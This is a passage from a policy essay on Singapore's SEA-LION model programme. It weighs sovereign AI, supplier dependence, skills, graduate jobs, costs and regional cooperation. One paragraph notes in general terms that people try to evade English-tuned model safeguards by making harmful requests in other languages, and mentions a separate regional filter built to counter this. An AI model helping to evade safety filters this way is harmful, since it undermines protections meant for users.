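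Weights are also of little use without chips. AI Singapore needs few chips for training, as version 4.8 showed. Running a model for the whole public sector would take many more, and the November licensing measure could make those harder to get. Chips already in Singapore would presumably keep working, but expanding a fallback in an emergency might require new ones.

A model built from another model's weights starts with that model's biases. Chan lists data governance, censorship, cybersecurity and political influence among the concerns about Chinese platforms. Running Qwen in Singapore can keep users' data in the country, which addresses part of the data governance concern. It does not remove any political slant the model learned in training, and further training on 100 billion tokens of regional text may not either.

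American models have a similar problem with safety. Pereira told GovInsider that developers tune most global models for safety in English, so people try to get round the safeguards by making harmful requests in other languages. AI Singapore has trained a separate filter, SEA-Guard, to recognise harmful content from a Southeast Asian perspective. Because the filter is separate, an agency could keep it when switching models.

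### Ownership and choice

In *The Sovereignty Trap*, an essay from the National University of Singapore's AI Institute, Eric Orlowski argues that pursuing sovereign AI could leave Southeast Asia weaker. He defines sovereignty as a state's practical ability to shape the terms on which people build, buy, use and govern AI in its territory. Governments can lose sight of this and settle for ownership, such as having "our own model". They would still depend on others for chips, cloud services and much else, so the result comes close to what he calls performativity: "a language of ownership layered over continued structural dependence".

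Orlowski's objection is partly that prestige projects attract funds that governments could spend on less visible work, such as negotiating better contracts, testing systems independently and fitting them into public services.

Orlowski's essay does not discuss SEA-LION, which fits his description only in part. SEA-LION is a national project built on foreign models, but the government says openly that it is not a frontier model, and AI Singapore also produces tests and multilingual data, which are close to the investments Orlowski recommends. His criticism applies more to the word "sovereign" than to most of this work. It would apply fully if officials cited SEA-LION as proof that Singapore could withstand being cut off from foreign models.

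Josephine Teo, the digital minister, also rejects ownership as the goal. A race to possess chips, models, data and applications is "neither realistic nor helpful for most countries", she said in Jakarta on 17 June (Josephine Teo, 2026, *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Economic Summit*). She prefers to judge suppliers by value, whatever their country (AsiaOne, 2026, *Choose value over origin*). On a panel the same day, she advised companies to work out their options in case a provider's service became unavailable.

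She was speaking five days after the order against Anthropic, while Fable 5 was still offline. The order is a good reason to consider where a model comes from. A bank that picked the three best models on performance, price and security might end up with three American ones, and a single decision in Washington could in principle stop them all. To get the resilience she wants, a buyer has to ask which government could cut off each supplier. The answer matters much less for an open model that already runs on local machines.

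Chan argues that dependence becomes a vulnerability when a buyer cannot replace a supplier quickly, affordably and without serious disruption. In her account, access depends on politics as well as price, since countries that are neither America's adversaries nor its priority markets may get new models late or with features missing. A model must also work in the local language, and the buyer must be able to leave the supplier. A public agency, for example, may find that a cheap pilot has become too deeply embedded in its data systems to move.

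Chan expects governments in the region to hedge by combining American and Chinese technology, and warns that this could create more complicated forms of dependence. SEA-LION helps most with language and somewhat with the risk of losing access to models for political reasons. It does little to make leaving a supplier easier unless agencies design their systems to work with more than one model.

### Singapore's model and its neighbours

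SEA-LION serves Southeast Asia, but Singapore's government funds it and AI Singapore decides what goes into it. A Cambodian ministry that uses SEA-LION depends on Singapore much as AI Singapore depends on Alibaba. The ministry can keep and modify any version it has downloaded, but it has little control over the next one.

Countries with little money to build their own models are the most exposed to decisions about which languages SEA-LION handles well. The training for version 4.5 covered Tamil, an official language of Singapore, but not Khmer or Lao, the national languages of Cambodia and Laos. Version 4.8 then adopted Nvidia's tokeniser, even though it is inefficient in Khmer and Lao. Singapore's interests don't fully explain these decisions, since Khmer and Lao text is scarce and the tokeniser handles Tamil just as badly.

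Several neighbours have their own models. Malaysia has ILMU, the Vietnamese company VinAI released PhoGPT in 2023, and SCB 10X, which published the conversation with Teo, makes a Thai model called Typhoon. In *Why Asia-Pacific governments are taking different approaches to sovereign AI*, McLaughlin (2026) attributes the differences to resources and institutional maturity as well as ambition.

Orlowski worries that separate national projects will each be too small to give their countries any leverage. He suggests that governments pool evaluation, talent development and procurement standards, which they could do without agreeing on a single model. Malaysia, for example, could keep ILMU and still help write a shared set of tests, which would give it more influence over what counts as a good answer in Malay.

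Pereira told GovInsider that AI Singapore works with companies and governments elsewhere to create "offspring models" for languages with less data. Leslie Teo hopes that outside developers will help to sustain SEA-LION, as they did Linux and Android. SEA-LION is currently controlled more like Android, whose direction Google largely decides even though much of its code is open, than like Linux, which no single company controls.

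Singapore will have a chance to change this in 2027, when it chairs ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Josephine Teo promised in Jakarta that Singapore would invest more in shared digital goods, including language models. She did not say whether other members would help choose the languages, the data or the base models.

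## Local skills and whether building models is the way to get them

Teo regards the ability to work with models, rather than any particular model, as the lasting asset, because new versions of SEA-LION soon replace old ones, but engineers who have adapted one model can use what they learned on the next.

GovInsider reported that in his May 2026 talk, Teo said every nation needs three capabilities: evaluating AI models and how they use data, fine-tuning a model for a particular purpose, and being resilient. For example, a hospital group that wants a model to answer patients' calls would need all three. To evaluate the models, its staff might collect a few hundred real calls, agree on the right answers and count each model's mistakes. They would also ask where each supplier stores the recordings. To fine-tune the chosen model, engineers would train it on calls in which people mix English, Mandarin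 and dialect, each paired with a good reply. To test its resilience, the hospital could switch the model off for a day and see whether a substitute and human staff coped.

None of this requires a country to make its own base model. The hospital could test Gemini, fine-tune Gemma and keep Qwen in reserve. The need for skills therefore justifies SEA-LION only if Teo can also show that building models is a good way to get them.

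### Users and builders

Teo told Bloomberg in March 2026 that Singapore risks producing too many certified AI users and too few builders. The state's main tool is SkillsFuture, which subsidises courses throughout citizens' careers, and about 606,000 people took part in supported training in 2025. Teo complains that the process is too slow. Officials and training providers have to design, approve and roll out each course, and the content can be years out of date by the time it is approved, according to The Star.

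He also worries that firms are hiring fewer beginners. "Junior employees are cheap. AI is cheaper, though," he said. A firm that pays to train a beginner can lose them to a rival. Beginners used to repay some of the training cost by doing routine work. If AI does that work for less, each firm has less reason to hire them, even though all firms will need experienced staff later. Teo therefore wants the state to treat early-career training as a public good.

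The figure of 606,000 is a poor measure of AI training. It covers subsidised training in every subject, according to SkillsFuture Singapore's *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026). Security and food and beverages were among the most popular areas for people spending their training credits. Some of those credits expired at the end of 2025, which helped push the total up from 555,000 the year before. The agency has since tightened course approval so that training providers involve employers more. This could make courses more useful but is unlikely to make approval faster.

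Lim and Teo take up the same theme in their July 2026 column, subtitled "Commercialisation, not being conversant, is the real metric". They call the usual promise of AI literacy for everyone incomplete, though not wrong. The Business Times lists one other column by Teo, "The AI work that will compound for Asean". "Compound" is an investor's word for returns that build on earlier returns, and it can apply to skills and datasets but mostly not to a model that its makers soon replace.

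Commercialisation is a demanding test, but it does not favour SEA-LION. A start-up with a profitable product built on Claude would pass it, while an engineer who spent a year adapting a model that nobody pays to use would fail.

Others at AI Singapore have a different emphasis. In January 2026 the organisation convened a roundtable on the workforce. Chung's summary, *AI Ready ASEAN National Policy Roundtable #1*, urges Singapore to shift from a narrow focus on technical specialists towards people who combine AI with knowledge of their own field, and adds that simply hiring more data scientists no longer works. Tan, the senior minister of state, had asked for much the same at the SEA-LION summit, where he called such people "bilingual".

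The disagreement with Teo is smaller than it looks. Chung also wants "AI translators", who automate work with tools that require little or no programming. An accountant who uses such tools to make a program that checks invoices is building with AI, even though she isn't training a language model.

### What the job figures show

The share of new graduates in full-time permanent jobs fell from 79.4 percent in 2024 to 74.4 percent in 2025. The Star presents this as a sign of how fast AI is changing the job market, but nobody has shown that AI caused it. The universities' announcement, SUSS's *More Support for Graduates in Seeking Employment as Employment Outcomes Dip* (2026), attributes the decline to economic uncertainty and weaker hiring, and does not mention AI.

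The survey also measures employment only at about six months after final examinations. The 2024 graduates were then two percentage points behind the previous year's, but both groups had reached 95 percent employment by 12 months. People Matters reported that around nine in ten of the 2025 graduates found work within 12 months, broadly in line with earlier years. The 12-month figures count any job, so they can't show whether full-time permanent work recovered too.

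Government statements are similarly cautious. The Ministry of Manpower's *Oral Answer to PQ on Impact of AI on fresh graduate hiring* (2026) reports that graduate employment has been broadly stable over the decade. Shawn Huang, who gave the answer in parliament, said AI's specific impact on entry-level professional jobs "remains uncertain", as quoted in HRD's *AI's impact on Singapore's entry-level roles still 'uncertain'*. Chung's summary likewise attributes the fall in entry-level recruitment to wider economic adjustment.

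Some evidence supports Teo. Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning (IAL) analysed about 15.3 million job postings with the Burning Glass Institute and found that entry-level roles had shrunk as a share of vacancies in both Singapore and the United States since generative AI appeared. IAL concludes that the squeeze on graduates began with those who started work after 2014, and that AI did not cause it but is making it worse. The timing alone can't separate AI's effect from that of the post-pandemic hiring slowdown. According to Tabla, Minister Ong Ye Kung has described a mechanism much like Teo's, in which some employers automate new hires' routine tasks and so remove the bottom rungs of the career ladder. He also said that AI was not causing mass job losses.

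If firms train fewer beginners for any reason, the country will later lack experienced workers, so Teo's remedy doesn't depend on the cause. The government already pays for part of the remedy through traineeships for fresh graduates, launched in October 2025, though these are not specifically for AI.

### Building with AI and building models

AI Singapore was training people to build AI years before it made SEA-LION. Its apprenticeship programme trains people by having them work on real problems from organisations such as Singapore General Hospital and the tax authority. By 2020 it had about 200 such cases, according to Thian's *AI training needs to move from being product-centred to outcome-driven*. Laurence Liew, AI Singapore's director of AI innovation, contrasts this with technology companies' courses, which he says centre on the companies' own products and often end in a multiple-choice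 test.

If apprentices can become builders without making a language model, the need for local skills justifies SEA-LION only if it teaches something more. Teo told the Tech For Good Institute in 2024 that SEA-LION builds expertise among AI engineers and scientists. The team had to design a tokeniser, find the right mixture of text and keep the models from getting worse at English. This experience may explain why AI Singapore checked how Nvidia's tokeniser handled Khmer and Lao. A ministry comparing only test scores could easily miss the tokeniser's weakness in those languages. Singapore needs some people who know how to do this work, but probably far fewer than it needs people who can build a useful product on someone else's model.

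The best evidence would be how many engineers SEA-LION has trained and where they work now, but neither Teo's 2024 interview nor Thian's article includes this information. The main SEA-LION paper has 31 authors. If the national programme had trained ten times that many people, its S$70 million would come to about S$226,000 each. The money also paid for data, models and computing, so this is not the cost of the training alone, but it does suggest that skills alone would be an expensive reason to build models.

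People are also a less permanent asset than Teo's argument implies because, unlike published datasets, they can leave. Chung describes small firms that go back to their old ways of working once trained staff move on. An engineer who leaves AI Singapore for a local bank spreads the skill within the country, but one who leaves for California takes it abroad.

### A seat at the table

Teo also thinks that builders get a say in how AI develops. He told Bloomberg that on some decisions about technology, "if you're not at the table, you cannot say so". Long before a product goes on sale, its developer decides, for example, which languages the tokeniser handles well and which answers count as harmful, so a country that only buys AI can either accept the result or refuse it.

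There is little evidence that building a modest model brings such a say. Teo's seat on the UN's scientific panel is the closest example, and his work on SEA-LION presumably helped him get it. But the journalist Maria Ressa co-chairs the same panel without having built a model. The panel also has no power over what Google or Alibaba builds.

AI Singapore's partnerships with both companies give it a more direct way to influence them, but don't guarantee that it will. When AI Singapore adopted Nvidia's model, it accepted the tokeniser unchanged, including its faults. The case for influence would be more convincing if a frontier developer had changed a model because SEA-HELM exposed a weakness, but Teo did not give Bloomberg such an example.

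Josephine Teo, the digital minister, has used an analogy with aviation that weighs against building models. In MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at CNBC Converge Live 2025* (2025), she said Singapore became an air hub without owning aircraft technology, since Boeing and Airbus are both foreign. She added that a country would still want its own champions, and mentioned Singapore Airlines and the local firms that maintain and repair aircraft.

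SEA-LION is more like the repair firms than like Boeing, because its engineers know other companies' models well enough to modify them. A large airline can also press a manufacturer for changes by placing big orders. Similarly, Southeast Asian governments that bought AI together might get more attention from developers than any one of them would by having its own model.

### The cost of building

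The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, has published an essay against sovereign foundation models for Australia. According to the essay, success in AI requires data, a great deal of capital, expertise and fast computing. Australia doesn't have enough data, and its taxpayers may not want to fund the rest. Other techniques might also replace today's models, which would waste the money. If AI companies can't find a lasting way to make money, governments may end up supporting them for years, as some governments do with steelmakers. The essay names Singapore, France and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that have decided they must have sovereign AI.

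Most of the cost argument is about building world-class models from scratch, so it doesn't apply to SEA-LION. US government spending on AI research, which the essay puts at an estimated US$3.1 billion for 2024, was more than a hundred times the yearly average for Singapore's S$70 million language model programme. That S$70 million is equal to only about 7 percent of the more than S$1 billion that, according to The Star, Singapore has committed to becoming an AI hub.

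The argument about wasted money is harder to answer. In Google's own tests, its improvements to Gemma had removed almost all of SEA-LION's advantage by version 4, so some of the work on that version lost its value quickly. AI Singapore could have spent the same money on more apprentices or more Khmer data. The essay similarly recommends that Australia improve data sharing and give people stronger incentives to live, work and study there. Teo would probably agree that these last longer than a model, but he thinks building models helps to produce them.

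### Deployment before invention

Other critics think Singapore should worry less about who makes AI and more about whether it is used. The economist Bruno Sergi argues this in *The AI race belongs to those who deploy it quickly* (The Straits Times, 2026). He cites Japan, where civil servants began using generative AI across ministries in 2026, and India, where the BHASHINI platform gives citizens access to public services in more than 22 local languages.

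BHASHINI is an awkward example for Teo, because India's government also paid for language data and translation models to make it work. NHG Health had the same need with its voice bot. When the available models handle a language badly, someone has to improve them before a service can launch.

Tan Chong Huat and Tan Poh Hwee focus more on how Singapore measures success. In a 2026 Straits Times article, *Singapore has an AI strategy, but does it have a deployment plan?*, they argue that pilot projects show effort but not economic value, and that grants should lead to measurable adoption. Policy seems to be moving in this direction. In *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment*, Yu (2026) describes a strategy that now centres on getting companies to use AI, transforming whole sectors and securing access to computing power.

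Teo accepts much of this. In his conversation with SCB 10X, he said that people, process and policy hold companies back more often than models do. He advised companies to rent computing power and prove a return before buying hardware, and to do "boring" work such as cleaning data and monitoring. A better regional model would not help many small firms much. According to Chung's summary, they have never documented how they work, so their data is in poor shape and AI brings them no return even with a grant.

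### Who would share the upkeep

Teo's comparison of SEA-LION with Linux, the open-source operating system, also bears on cost, because outside developers would share the upkeep. Linux lasts because improvements accumulate. When a programmer at one company fixes a fault, the maintainers add the fix to the shared code, and every later version can include it. Companies that depend on Linux pay engineers to do this because each company benefits from the others' work.

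Improvements to a language model are harder to pool than improvements to Linux. A company that fine-tunes SEA-LION gets its own copy with billions of altered parameters, and AI Singapore can't pick out the useful changes as it could with a few lines of code. Merging models generally works only when they descend from the same base, so after AI Singapore moves from Gemma to Nemotron, an outsider's improvements to the Gemma version are of little direct use. Data and test questions are much more like Linux code, because anyone can add to them and AI Singapore can use them for its next model.

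The number of outside contributors, or of the test questions and text they had supplied, would be better evidence of whether the Linux comparison holds than the number of downloads. Download counts can't settle the question because a download adds nothing to the project.

Liew holds AI Singapore to a stricter standard. He told Thian that it will have failed if it still exists in its current form in five years, because companies should by then be able to do its work faster and more cheaply themselves. SEA-LION would then need someone else willing to choose its next base model and pay for the training.
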